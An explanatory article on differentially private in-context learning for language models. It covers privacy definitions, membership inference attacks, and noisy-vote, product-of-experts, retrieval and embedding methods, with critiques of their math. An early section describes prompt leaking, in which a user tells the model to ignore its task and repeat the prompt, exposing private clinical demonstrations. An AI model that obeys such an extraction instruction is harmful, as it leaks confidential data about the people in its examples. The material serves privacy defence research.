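# Differentially private demonstrations for in-context learning: how the main methods work and what they cost

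## Private examples in prompts and what differential privacy promises

Differentially private in-context learning is a family of methods that let a large language model learn a task from confidential examples while mathematically limiting what its output can reveal about any one example. In-context learning, which became popular with GPT-3 in 2020, means placing a few worked examples in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, without changing the model's weights. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, defines what a computation on personal data must do to protect the people in the data. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. Three research groups independently combined the two ideas in 2023.

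Suppose a clinic wants a model to sort incoming case notes by department. A staff member writes a prompt with a one-line instruction and four old notes, each followed by the right department, and the clinic's software appends each new note to that prompt. Each old note with its answer is a demonstration. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Panda and colleagues, 2023) writes S for the list of demonstrations and Q for the new query. The model returns the answer A with the highest probability given S followed by Q. This requires no training and works with ordinary paid access to a commercial model. The answers are usually better than with zero-shot prompting, where the model gets the instruction but no demonstrations.

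Every request now includes the four old notes, so a user may be able to extract them. Suppose one describes a 58-year-old beekeeper who collapsed after a sting while taking an experimental heart drug. If a user replaces the new note with an instruction to ignore the task and repeat the text above, the model may return the beekeeper's note. Wu and colleagues describe this kind of prompt leaking, using health records as their example, and point out that people have already used it to extract proprietary prompts from real systems. Tang, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation*, start from the same concern about clinical reports.

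### Leaks through the answers themselves

A clinic could try to block copied text with a filter, or have the software return only a department and a probability, but the outputs could still leak private information in a subtler way. *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) first demonstrated this leak with a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a system's outputs whether a given record was in its private data. If all the demonstrations come from an HIV clinic, learning that a patient's record is among them reveals the patient's diagnosis.

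In this simple attack, the attacker takes candidate texts with known labels, sends each one to the system as an ordinary query, and checks the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A model tends to give the correct label a higher probability when the example and its answer are already in the prompt, so an unusually high probability suggests that the text is one of the prompt's examples.

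Duan and colleagues tried this attack on GPT-3 Babbage, a smaller GPT-3 model, with four standard text classification datasets. For each dataset they built 100 prompts with one demonstration each, and compared that member with 50 non-members drawn at random from the same dataset. They scored the attack by AUC, the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On DBPedia, where the task is to name the topic of a Wikipedia extract, the average AUC was 0.84, which means the member outranked about 42 of the 50 non-members in an average prompt. Results were similar on the other three datasets, and on GPT-2 with four demonstrations per prompt.

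This set-up favors the attacker, who has the exact text of the candidate record and sees probabilities as well as labels, though *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) studies attacks that need only the model's predictions. Using a single demonstration also helps the attacker, and *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* found that later attacks were strongest with only one. The models tested are also old. Still, the experiment shows that the leak exists and that exploiting it takes no special skill.

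In a follow-up, *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) compared prompting with fine-tuning, in which training on the private data changes the model's weights. They generated 1,000 four-demonstration prompts for GPT-2 and kept the 50 most accurate. They then measured the share of members (examples used in the prompt or in fine-tuning) that an attacker could identify while wrongly accusing only one non-member in a thousand. On the news dataset AGNews, the attacker identified 22% of the prompted examples and 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples. On the film-review dataset SST-2, the figures were 14% and 0.2%. These are averages, and results varied widely between prompts because each had only four members to find. At this strict threshold, prompting was more than five times as exposed as fine-tuning on all four datasets, though on TREC, a dataset of questions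 to sort by type, fine-tuning was more exposed when the attacker was allowed 10% false accusations. The greater exposure of prompting at the strict threshold is unsurprising, since each of four examples in a prompt influences the answer far more than one example among thousands in a training run.

The same paper proposes a defence that queries the model with many prompts built from disjoint data, then averages the outputs or takes a majority vote. This brought the success rate of this particular attack close to chance, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on what a better attack could achieve. The other methods in the field are designed to provide that limit.

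### Why removing names does not settle it

Tang and colleagues argue that removing names, addresses and record numbers from the notes before they go into the prompt is not enough, because a text without identifiers can still point to one person if the reader knows, for example, that only one patient has a particular disease or treatment. The beekeeper's note can likewise identify the patient without a name.

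In the classic case of re-identification, a Massachusetts agency in the mid-1990s released health records of state employees without names, addresses or social security numbers. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) recounts how Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter roll for $20 and matched the records against it. Six people in Cambridge shared Governor William Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney sent the governor's medical records to his office. She later estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth were likely enough to identify 87% of the US population.

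Language models give an attacker more information to use, because free text is full of context and a model can help interpret it. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) review attacks that recover sensitive facts from masked prompts. They conclude that masking gives no rigorous protection and can mislead people who rely on it. Masking also does little to prevent membership inference, because an attacker who holds a copy of the note can delete the same names from it and run the attack as before.

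Publishing only summaries can also reveal private data if the summaries are exact. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees, hires one more person, and then announces an average of $505,000. Neither announcement reveals anyone's pay on its own, but together they show that the new employee earns $630,000. If the company had added random noise to both averages, readers could not have told whether the rise came from the new salary or from the noise. Any definition of privacy must require some randomness of this kind if it is to hold under repeated releases.

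### The definition

Differential privacy takes the comparison in that example, the same dataset with and without one person, and turns it into a requirement. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one record. A mechanism M is any randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

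Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The rule also holds with D and D′ swapped, so one record can neither raise nor lower the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε, apart from the additive term δ. This bound holds regardless of the attacker's computing power or outside knowledge, even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset.

Definitions of a neighbour vary. Under the add-or-remove convention, D′ is D with one record added or removed. Under the replace-one convention, D′ has the same size as D, but one record has different contents. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, count a replace-one guarantee as roughly twice as strong at the same ε. They warn against comparing ε values across conventions. That advice is hard to follow here because Wu and colleagues define neighbours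 as datasets that "only differ in one data point", which fits either convention.

The definition of a record matters at least as much. In prompting research, a record is nearly always one demonstration. If a patient has five notes in the clinic's files, a guarantee of ε = 1 per note weakens at worst to ε = 5 for the patient, and the factor e^ε grows from about 2.7 to about 148.

ε is easier to judge when converted to the factor e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the beekeeper's note is in the private data. Ignoring δ, seeing the mechanism's output can raise that belief to at most 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

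The same arithmetic applies to the attacks above. Let S be the set of outputs that lead the attacker to declare "member". Under the definition, the rate of correct accusations is at most e^ε times the rate of false ones, plus δ. If the attacker wrongly accuses one non-member in a thousand, ε = 1 limits correct accusations to 0.27% of members plus δ, compared with 22% in the AGNews experiment on unprotected prompts. At ε = 8, the bound allows the attacker to identify nearly all members.

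Ponomareva and colleagues nonetheless call ε below 10 reasonable and ε below 1 strong. Any argument for the larger values has to be that real attackers are much weaker than the worst case, since they seldom know all the other records and often see only one release. That may well be right, but it is an empirical claim about attackers, and the formula does not support it.

Researchers want the allowance δ to be well below 1/n, where n is the number of records, because δ = 1/n permits a mechanism that exposes someone every time. Consider a mechanism that picks one of the n records at random and publishes it in full. Swapping one record changes the outcome only if that record is picked, so under the replace-one convention the mechanism satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest δ = 1/n^1.1 as an example of a small enough value.

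Differential privacy deliberately leaves out some harms. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of a smoker who joins a study in the 1950s that finds that smoking causes lung cancer. The smoker's insurer reads the study and raises the premium. Differential privacy does not count this as a breach, because the study would have reached the same finding without the smoker. In-context learning needs this allowance so that the model can learn from the notes that collapse after a sting belongs with the allergy department, provided that the lesson does not depend on one patient. The guarantees also limit only what people can learn from the released output, and do not cover the company that hosts the model.

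Readers can learn very little about a product from the label "differentially private" alone. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote its guidelines for evaluating differential privacy to help organisations think through promises about privacy. Its example is a software vendor who promises that re-identification will be impossible. A usable claim includes ε, δ, the unit of protection and the definition of "neighbour".

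### The standard tools

Nearly every method for private demonstrations combines a few standard parts. The parts that add noise all start from sensitivity, the most that one record can change a computed quantity. For example, a count of patients with asthma has sensitivity 1 because adding or removing one patient changes it by at most 1.

The Gaussian mechanism releases a number, or a list of numbers, with bell-curve noise added. If f(D) is the true value and Δ its sensitivity, measured as straight-line (Euclidean) distance when f is a list, the output is

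f(D) + N(0, σ²Δ²), with σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

and for a list each entry gets its own independent noise. This choice of σ is valid for ε below 1; for larger ε, software works out the noise numerically. For the asthma count with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise has a standard deviation of about 9.7 patients. That hardly matters in a count of 3,000 and ruins a count of 6.

Noise makes no sense when the output is a word or a category. The exponential mechanism handles that case by choosing at random in favour of good options. Each option y has a score q(y; D), for instance its number of votes, and the mechanism picks y with probability proportional to

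exp(ε · q(y; D) / 2Δ).

The 2 is there because changing one record can shift both the weight of the chosen option and the sum of all the weights, each by a factor of up to e^(ε/2), for a combined factor of up to e^ε. *Selection Problems, the Exponential Mechanism, and Report Noisy Max* (Smith, 2023) gives the example of an election among 100 names in which each voter may approve as many names as they like. With ε = 0.5, there is a 99% probability that the selected name has at most about 37 fewer votes than the true leader. Publishing all 100 totals privately would require adding Laplace noise (another common kind) of about 200 votes to each.

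Report-noisy-max gets to nearly the same place by a simpler route. It adds independent noise to every score and releases only the name of the option that comes out on top:

output = the y that maximises q(y; D) + Z_y.

Smith's version draws each Z_y from an exponential distribution with mean 2Δ/ε and has the same accuracy bound as the exponential mechanism. With Gumbel noise, it is equivalent to the exponential mechanism. Wu and colleagues use Gaussian noise because its privacy loss is well studied. Every variant reduces privacy loss by keeping the noisy totals secret.

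Composition is the adding up of privacy loss over repeated releases from the same data. In the basic form the parameters simply add, so k releases at (ε, δ) cost (kε, kδ). Advanced composition gives a better total when k is large and ε small: for any δ′ above zero, the k releases together satisfy differential privacy with

ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1) and δ_total = kδ + δ′.

For 10,000 releases at ε = 0.01 each, basic composition gives a total ε of 100, which is a worthless guarantee. The advanced formula with δ′ = 10⁻⁶ gives about 6.3. Current software tracks the distribution of the privacy loss numerically and often gives an even lower total. The total that the data's owner is willing to allow is called the privacy budget.

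The post-processing rule says that nothing done to a differentially private output can weaken the guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the private data again. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and g is any function that does not use D, then g(M(D)) is also (ε, δ)-differentially private. For example, g could be copying, editing or publishing the output, or feeding it to another model.

Amplification by subsampling rewards an operator who uses only a secret random part of the data for each release. Suppose every record enters the sample independently with probability q, a scheme known as Poisson sampling. A mechanism that is (ε, δ)-private on the sample then has, for the full dataset and add-or-remove neighbours, the smaller parameters

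ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ.

A 1% sample lowers ε = 1 to about 0.017, nearly a sixtyfold reduction, but lowers ε = 8 only to 3.4. The reduction depends on outsiders not knowing which records were sampled.

### Paying for every answer or paying once

Under these rules, a designer can choose where to add the noise. One option is to protect each answer, as Wu and colleagues do. When a query arrives, the model answers it several times with different private demonstrations, and the user gets the result of a noisy vote. Each result is a new release from the private data, so composition applies to every query. Their classification tests assume 10,000 queries, so each vote needs enough noise to keep the whole series within the privacy budget. When the budget runs out, the clinic must go back to zero-shot prompting or accept a weaker guarantee.

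The other option is to protect the prompt. The operator uses the private data to build something reusable, incurs all the privacy loss during construction, and then stops using the original notes. Tang and colleagues build synthetic demonstrations, and their problem definition requires the system to answer an infinite number of queries without exceeding (ε, δ). Post-processing makes this possible because the model answers each new query from the protected prompt, without using the notes. Duan and colleagues obtain the same property in their 2023 paper with two other constructions: public texts labeled by a noisy vote, and trainable vectors that stand in for words in the prompt. Construction may take many noisy steps, and composition applies to all of them, but the total privacy loss is fixed once the prompt is finished.

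There is a case for private predictions, even though a private prompt can be reused without limit. Ponomareva and colleagues rank private predictions as the weakest form of protection, because only the predictions are safe to share, but add that in theory they may need much less noise. A vote has to get only one known question right, whereas a reusable prompt has to work for questions nobody has asked yet, and any damage from noise during its construction affects every later answer. However, voting takes several model calls per query, while a finished prompt takes one. A clinic with two hundred notes to sort this month could reasonably choose private predictions, and a public service that doesn't know how many people will use it could choose a reusable prompt.

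## A noisy vote on every answer

Wu and colleagues call their system DP-ICL. For tasks with a fixed list of answers, such as the clinic's departments, it protects each prediction with a noisy vote. The design is a case of sample-and-aggregate, a method from 2007 that splits private data into disjoint subsets, computes a result on each, and releases a noisy combination. When a new note arrives, the clinic's software would take these steps:

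1. Draw a secret random sample of the private examples, including each one independently with probability q.
2. Split the sample into N disjoint subsets.
3. Write one prompt per subset, with that subset's examples followed by the new note.
4. Send the N prompts to the model and record the department that each one returns.
5. Count the votes for every department on the list, including those with none.
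6. Add independent Gaussian noise to every count and release only the department with the highest noisy count.

If c_i is the number of votes for label i, the released answer is

output = the i that maximises c_i + N(0, σ²).

Departments with no votes need noise too. Without it, a rare department could win only when a particular note was in the data, so a win would reveal that the note was there.

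### How much noise the vote needs

Because the subsets are disjoint, each private note appears in at most one prompt, so replacing the beekeeper's note can change at most one vote. If that vote moves from allergy to cardiology, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1. The sensitivity is the straight-line distance between the old and new lists of counts, √(1² + 1²) = √2. It stays the same however badly the model behaves, because even a prompt that would leak its notes word for word gets only one vote for one department.

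Wu and colleagues put this value into the standard formula for Gaussian noise:

σ = √2 · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε = 2√(ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, measured in votes, and already includes the sensitivity factor. The formula's privacy guarantee covers the whole list of noisy counts, and choosing the winner from that list is post-processing. The clinic could therefore publish the noisy counts too without weakening the guarantee.

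For one query at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, without subsampling, ln(125,000) is about 11.7 and σ is about 6.9 votes. Suppose there are two departments and ten prompts, of which nine produce the answer allergy and one produces cardiology, so allergy leads by 8 votes. The difference between two independent noise terms has a standard deviation of √2 × 6.9, or about 9.7, so allergy wins about 80% of the time. With four departments and votes of 9, 1, 0 and 0, allergy's chance of winning drops to about 63%, because the noise can now put any of three rivals ahead.

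The formula does not contain N, so a hundred prompts need no more noise than ten. If they split 90 to 10, the lead is 80 votes while the noise stays the same, and the chance of a wrong result is less than one in a quadrillion. The noise is therefore very unlikely to change the result when many prompts agree, but a close vote is likely to come out at random. This is roughly what a privacy method should do, because a single note could decide a close vote.

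The formula also adds more noise than necessary at small ε. *SnapAudit* (Xia, Liu and Xiong, 2025), which tests whether such systems provide the privacy they are supposed to, replaced it with an exact numerical calculation. At ε = 1, the exact method needs only about 5.3 votes of noise, which raises the 9-to-1 majority's chance from 80% to about 86%. At ε = 16, the formula adds too little noise.

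### From one query to 10,000

Suppose a clinic that sorts notes all day needs to answer 10,000 queries within a total of ε = 1. It has 8,000 examples and, for each query, splits all of them into 2,000 prompts of four. Each count would need noise of about 530 votes. A 90% majority would lead by 1,600 votes, so it would still win about 98% of the time. But the clinic would have to pay for 2,000 model calls per query, or 20 million in all.

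Subsampling with q = 0.005 cuts the number of calls by a factor of 200. Each query draws about 40 of the 8,000 examples, enough for ten prompts of four. A given note has a 1 in 200 chance of being used for any one answer, and outsiders don't know when it is, so less noise is needed to protect it. A standard approximation puts the necessary noise at about 2.8 votes for the same 10,000 queries and the same total budget. A 9-to-1 majority again wins about 98% of the time. In this example, subsampling hardly changes the accuracy because the lower noise offsets the smaller number of votes.

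Wu and colleagues compute the total numerically, and their bound also holds for an attacker who reads each answer before choosing the next query.

Although more voters help a noisy vote, putting more examples in each prompt can make it less accurate. Ten prompts with 16 examples each need a sample four times as large as ten prompts with four each, so each note takes part more often and the vote needs more noise. When Wu and colleagues kept ten prompts and increased the examples in each to 8 and 16, accuracy fell by about 10% and 20%, although it stayed level without noise.

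One practical advantage of protecting answers is that the data isn't built into anything permanent. If a patient asks the clinic to delete a note, staff can remove it from the pool, and no later answer will depend on it. Deletion doesn't undo what earlier answers revealed about the note, but ε limits how much they could reveal.

### What the 2023 tests found

Wu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3 models with ten prompts of four examples each, δ = 10⁻⁵, and enough noise to cover 10,000 queries. Babbage has about 1.3 billion parameters and Davinci 175 billion. SST-2 has two labels, AGNews four and TREC six. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Vote without noise" uses the same ten prompts and releases the answer with the most votes. "One prompt" is ordinary in-context learning with four examples.

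| Dataset and model | Zero-shot | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | Vote without noise | One prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, Babbage | 86.6 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 91.9 |
| SST-2, Davinci | 94.2 | 95.1 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
| AGNews, Babbage | 52.6 | 75.5 | 81.0 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 68.8 |
| TREC, Babbage | 23.0 | 24.5 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 27.0 |
| TREC, Davinci | 79.6 | 73.3 | 83.9 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 79.1 |

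On AGNews, the private vote at ε = 1 beat an ordinary prompt with no privacy because four random examples make an unreliable prompt. Accuracy with one prompt varied with a standard deviation of 11 points, and a vote over ten prompts reduces that variation. Comparing the private vote with the vote without noise is a fairer way to measure the effect of privacy on accuracy. That gap was 6.7 points at ε = 1 and 1.2 points at ε = 3. Wu and colleagues call the effect marginal, citing SST-2, where the gap was only 0.04 points for Babbage at ε = 3.

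Babbage did poorly on TREC at every privacy setting. Even non-private demonstrations raised its accuracy only from 23% to 27%, so the noise had little benefit to remove, and the small gap between private and non-private accuracy isn't evidence that the method works well. The examples did help Davinci when ten prompts voted, but at ε = 1 the noise left its accuracy 6 points below zero-shot. A clinic in that position would have gotten better answers by leaving out the examples, which would have used none of its privacy budget.

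Demonstrations can also lower accuracy even before any noise is added. On SST-2, the accuracy of GPT-3 Ada, the smallest model tested, fell from 86.2% with no examples to 70.9% with four. Wu and colleagues advise comparing zero-shot prompting with in-context learning before deploying the system. That comparison should use public or already protected data, because choosing a method by its score on private notes itself uses those notes.

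These figures are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI has withdrawn the model used, and Wu, Panda and colleagues warn on their code page, *DP ICL*, that some of the experiments may no longer be directly repeatable. They have archived the individual predictions, so others can still rerun the voting step with different noise. A current model would start from a much higher zero-shot accuracy on these datasets, leaving less room for private examples to improve it.

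### Adding up probabilities instead of votes

A vote treats a prompt that gives allergy a 55% probability the same as one that gives it 95%. With a hundred prompts this hardly matters, but with four or eight it discards much of the information. *Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the probabilities. Its method is meant for private collections of five to fifty examples, such as a few emails an assistant has looked up, which are too small for drawing a 0.5% sample.

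Their method rests on an approximation called a product of experts. Let x be the query, y a possible answer, and C₁ to C_J the private examples. The model's prediction from all the examples together is replaced by a product of predictions that each use one example:

p(y | x, C₁, …, C_J) ≈ (1/Z) · p(y | x, C₁) · … · p(y | x, C_J),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a sum is easy to protect because each example contributes one term. For an answer that is a single token (a word or piece of a word), the algorithm works as follows:

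1. For each example, prompt the model with that example and the query, and read off the log-probability of every label.
2. Clip each log-probability to the range from −γ to 0.
3. Add up the clipped values for each label to get its score s(y).
4. Choose a label at random with probability proportional to exp(ε · s(y) / 2γ).

The last step applies the exponential mechanism, which needs no δ. Its sensitivity is γ because replacing one example can change any label's score by at most γ. For a longer answer, the algorithm repeats the whole procedure for each token and divides the privacy budget among the tokens.

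The paper describes the clipping inconsistently. The main text and the formula in the appendix both set any value outside the range to 0, but other passages make clear that values below −γ are meant to rise to −γ. Romijnders and colleagues write that clipped probabilities lie between e^(−γ) and 1, and the largest distortion they measured from clipping was 13.5 percentage points, which matches a floor of e^(−2) = 13.5%. Xia and colleagues also use a floor in their version. The privacy guarantee holds under either reading, because both keep every value between −γ and 0. Only the floor gives sensible answers, though, because a log-probability of 0 means certainty. With γ = 2, setting out-of-range values to 0 would give the best possible score to a label with a 1% probability, whose log-probability is −4.6.

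With the floor at −2, a prompt that gives allergy 55% and cardiology 45% adds 0.2 to allergy's lead, while one that gives them 95% and 5% adds 1.95, close to the maximum of 2. Relative to the sensitivity, a confident prompt therefore counts about as much as a hard vote, and an uncertain one counts much less.

Much of the method's advantage for a single answer may come from the exponential mechanism rather than its use of probabilities. In the earlier example at ε = 1, a 9-to-1 majority won about 80% of the time with Gaussian noise. With the exponential mechanism applied to the same hard votes, it would win 98% of the time. Romijnders and colleagues refer to Wu and colleagues for the noise in their hard-vote baseline, and that noise is Gaussian, so the comparison appears to change both the scoring and the random mechanism. The exponential mechanism's advantage is largest for a single answer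 and mostly disappears over a long series, where Gaussian noise is efficient.

### Are the examples independent?

The product formula leaves out anything the model learns by comparing examples. Given two notes about chest pain, one sent to cardiology and one to allergy, the model may learn a distinction that it couldn't learn from either note alone. Wu and colleagues' method also leaves out comparisons between subsets, though the model can still compare four examples in one prompt.

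Romijnders and colleagues offer a theorem to justify the approximation. They assume that the full prompt's log-probability is a sum of separate contributions from each example plus an interaction term, and that the interaction term stays below a fixed size however many examples there are. As J grows, the sum of the contributions grows and the interaction matters less. The theorem therefore assumes the disputed point, that interactions stay bounded.

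The proof also has a gap. It divides the scores by J so that they converge to an average, then omits the factor J when it turns them back into probabilities. With the factor restored, the probabilities concentrate on the top label instead of approaching the distribution named in the theorem. At most, the argument supports the weaker conclusion that the full prompt and the separate prompts will agree on the top label when there are many examples.

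An experiment with images tests this more directly. The model sees pictures labelled with five made-up names, such as "blicket" and "dax", which it can learn only from the demonstrations, and must then name a new picture. With no privacy noise, a full prompt was 89.0% accurate with four examples and 89.8% with 20. Multiplying separate predictions gave 82.6% and 83.3%. Assuming independence thus lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points, and the gap did not shrink with more examples, which is hard to reconcile with a vanishing interaction term. Hard votes without noise gave 76.0% with four examples and 82.6% with 20, so keeping the probabilities helped mainly when there were few examples.

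### Results on arithmetic and images

The next table shows accuracy in percent with privacy noise, for 4, 8 and 20 examples. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems. Romijnders and colleagues scored only the first digit of the answer, so the task is a choice among ten labels, which is much easier than solving the problem. Zero-shot accuracy was 14% on GSM8K and 20% on the image task.

| Method | GSM8K, 4 | GSM8K, 8 | GSM8K, 20 | Images, 4 | Images, 8 | Images, 20 |
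|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, no privacy | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.0 | 89.0 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Noisy hard vote | 15.7 | 20.3 | 36.5 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 37.3 | 40.9 | 43.1 | 35.1 | 53.7 | 78.7 |

The product of experts performed best in every comparison, and it also beat the hard vote on three text classification datasets. On GSM8K with four examples, the hard vote was barely better than zero-shot, while the product of experts kept most of the benefit of the demonstrations.

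The image results use a strict privacy guarantee, ε = 1, which severely limits accuracy when there are only a few examples. For this task the method put two images in each prompt, so four examples made only two prompts. Even if both prompts gave the right name a probability of 1, it would be sampled only about 40% of the time. The reported accuracy of 35.1% is close to that maximum. With 20 examples the maximum rises to 97%, and the quality of the predictions becomes the main limit.

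Some other figures look doubtful by the same arithmetic. The appendix repeats the image test with another model, InternVL3.5, and reports 67.8% with four examples. At ε = 1 the formula cannot produce more than 65%, even with one image per prompt, so that run must have used a larger ε or a different procedure. The appendix also implies that the GSM8K runs used ε = 1, because it reserves ε = 4 for the text classification tables, but the GSM8K figures look too high for that. Even if four prompts all gave the right digit 100% probability, the method would output it only 45% of the time, and the model is right only 44% of the time without any privacy. A value such as ε = 4 would fit the results better.

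These numbers aren't comparable with those in Wu and colleagues' table, because ε here covers a single answer, while in the 2023 tests ε = 1 was the total for 10,000 answers. If a user asks the product of experts 20 questions at ε = 1 each, the total can reach 20 under basic composition, which provides practically no protection. The method suits an assistant that answers one question from a small private collection and then moves on to other data. A service that keeps answering from the same eight notes would have to lower ε for each answer until the choice was nearly random.

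### Choosing the most similar examples

A different weakness of random sampling is that most of the examples it draws have little to do with the query. For a note about a collapse after a sting, the most helpful demonstrations are other notes about allergic reactions, but 40 random notes may include none. Ordinary systems solve this with nearest-neighbour search. They turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and retrieve the examples whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

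*Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot, 2025) combines this search with the noisy vote. The software retrieves the 40 closest examples, splits them into ten subsets of four, and votes as before. The privacy accounting is difficult because amplification by subsampling requires a secret sample, and here the query determines which records are used. An attacker who writes a query close to the beekeeper's note can make sure the note appears in one of the prompts.

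The vote stays protected as long as one record can change only one subset. If the beekeeper's note leaves the database, another note takes its place among the nearest 40, and the software has to put that note into the vacant slot. If it instead sorted the notes by similarity and divided them into ten groups of four again, every later note could shift and several votes could change. Koskela and colleagues require a stable retrieval rule and use exhaustive search, which compares the query with every record. Faster indexes first group records into clusters, and one record can shift the clusters, so such an index would need its own privacy protection.

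To make up for the lost amplification, they track privacy loss separately for each record, using the Rényi filter from *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020). Ordinary accounting counts every query against every record. With individual accounting, a question about a sting doesn't count against a note about a broken wrist, because the answer didn't depend on that note.

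The accounts use Rényi differential privacy, which measures the distance between the output distributions P and Q that result from two neighbouring datasets:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

The number α > 1 sets how much weight the measure gives to outputs that are much more likely under P than under Q. Losses measured this way add up over repeated releases, and a standard formula converts the total back to (ε, δ). The noisy vote has sensitivity √2, so each retrieval adds at most α/σ² to a record's privacy loss.

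The filter then works like a prepaid card:

1. At the start, every record is active and has the same allowance.
2. When a query arrives, the software works out what answering it would cost each active record.
3. Any record whose total would go over the allowance leaves the active set for good.
4. The software retrieves the nearest neighbours among the remaining records and releases the result of the noisy vote.

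Koskela and colleagues prove that the whole series of answers stays within the allowance, even when the user chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. However, their written definition of the individual loss needs a correction, because it compares the dataset with one in which the record has been replaced by any other. Under that definition, the sting query would use up some of even the wrist note's allowance, since the note's replacement could be a sting note that the search would retrieve. The accounting works as intended if the definition instead compares the dataset with one from which the record has been removed, which gives a guarantee under the add-or-remove convention.

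In their classification tests, Koskela and colleagues set the allowance so that each example could be used only once. They used OPT-1.3B, an open model about the size of GPT-3 Babbage, and averaged five runs of 200 test queries on each of two datasets, AGNews and TREC. Nearest-neighbour selection beat random selection by a wide margin on both, and also did better in tests of document question answering with larger models. On TREC, the accuracy of nearest-neighbour selection fell as ε approached 0.5, where the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 votes and there are only ten voters. More prompts per query would help, but would require more model calls and more retrieved examples.

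The method is more accurate but can answer far fewer queries. At 40 examples per query, each usable once, a clinic with 8,000 notes would run out after 200 queries, compared with 10,000 under random sampling. Common kinds of query keep retrieving the same notes, so the most useful ones would be used up first, and later patients with the same complaint would get answers based on less similar cases. A larger allowance lets each note be used more often, but every extra use requires either more noise or a weaker privacy guarantee. The method is therefore better suited to a large collection that receives varied questions than to one where thousands of people ask about the same thing.

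## Private answers in free text

Suppose the clinic also wants a one-sentence summary of each new note, in the style of summaries its doctors have already written. A vote over labels no longer works, because there is no short list of answers to count. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that writes up to 100 tokens can produce 50,000^100 different texts. Two prompts with different demonstrations will rarely produce the same one. A hundred prompts would usually give a hundred different summaries with one vote each, so the winner would be determined by the noise.

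The software could instead hold a vote on every token, but then each token is a new release from the private data. The product of experts from Romijnders and colleagues handles longer answers this way. For a 50-token answer with a total of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, advanced composition leaves about ε = 0.028 per token. Even if 20 private examples all gave the right token a probability of 1, the method could make it at most 1.33 times as likely as any wrong token, so the output would be gibberish with 50,000 tokens to choose from.

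Most methods therefore reduce each answer to something simpler, protect that, and then turn the result back into text.

### Averaging the answers

The first method in Wu and colleagues' paper, embedding aggregation, works with the meaning of whole answers:

1. Split a random sample of the private examples into N disjoint subsets, and have the model write one answer from each.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, here a list of about 1,500 numbers with length 1.
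3. Average the N embeddings and add Gaussian noise to every number.
4. Have the model write a set of candidate answers zero-shot, for instance 100 of them.
5. Release the candidate whose embedding is closest in direction to the noisy average.

The candidates use no private data, and choosing among them is post-processing, so only the average needs protection. If the beekeeper's note changes, at most one answer changes, and its embedding moves from some E to some E′. Both have length 1, so they are furthest apart when they point in opposite directions, at a distance of 2. The mean therefore moves by at most

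‖E − E′‖ / N ≤ 2/N.

With N = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard Gaussian formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.097 on each number for one query without subsampling. Over 1,500 numbers, the noise vector is almost four times as long as the average. The method still works because most of that noise points in directions that don't affect the choice. Suppose two candidates lie 0.5 apart, and their similarities to the true average are 0.9 and 0.8. The noise in that comparison has a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.097, or about 0.05, so the method picks the better candidate about 98% of the time.

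Wu and colleagues' proof uses a sensitivity of 1 instead, and their written algorithm adds the noise to the mean. For a mean of 100 embeddings, this adds 50 times too much noise, which would make the choice nearly random. Their good results suggest that the code scaled the noise to the sum of the embeddings, where the worst-case sensitivity is 2. A sensitivity of 1 would then be too low, unless no two answers had embeddings more than 60 degrees apart.

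A more practical weakness is that the released text is always a zero-shot answer. The private examples are used to pick the best of the 100 candidates, but they can't add a detail or style that none of the candidates has. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Answer quality hardly rose as ε grew, and the answers were still worse than those from ordinary in-context learning even without noise. Generating more candidates helps, but each one requires another model call.

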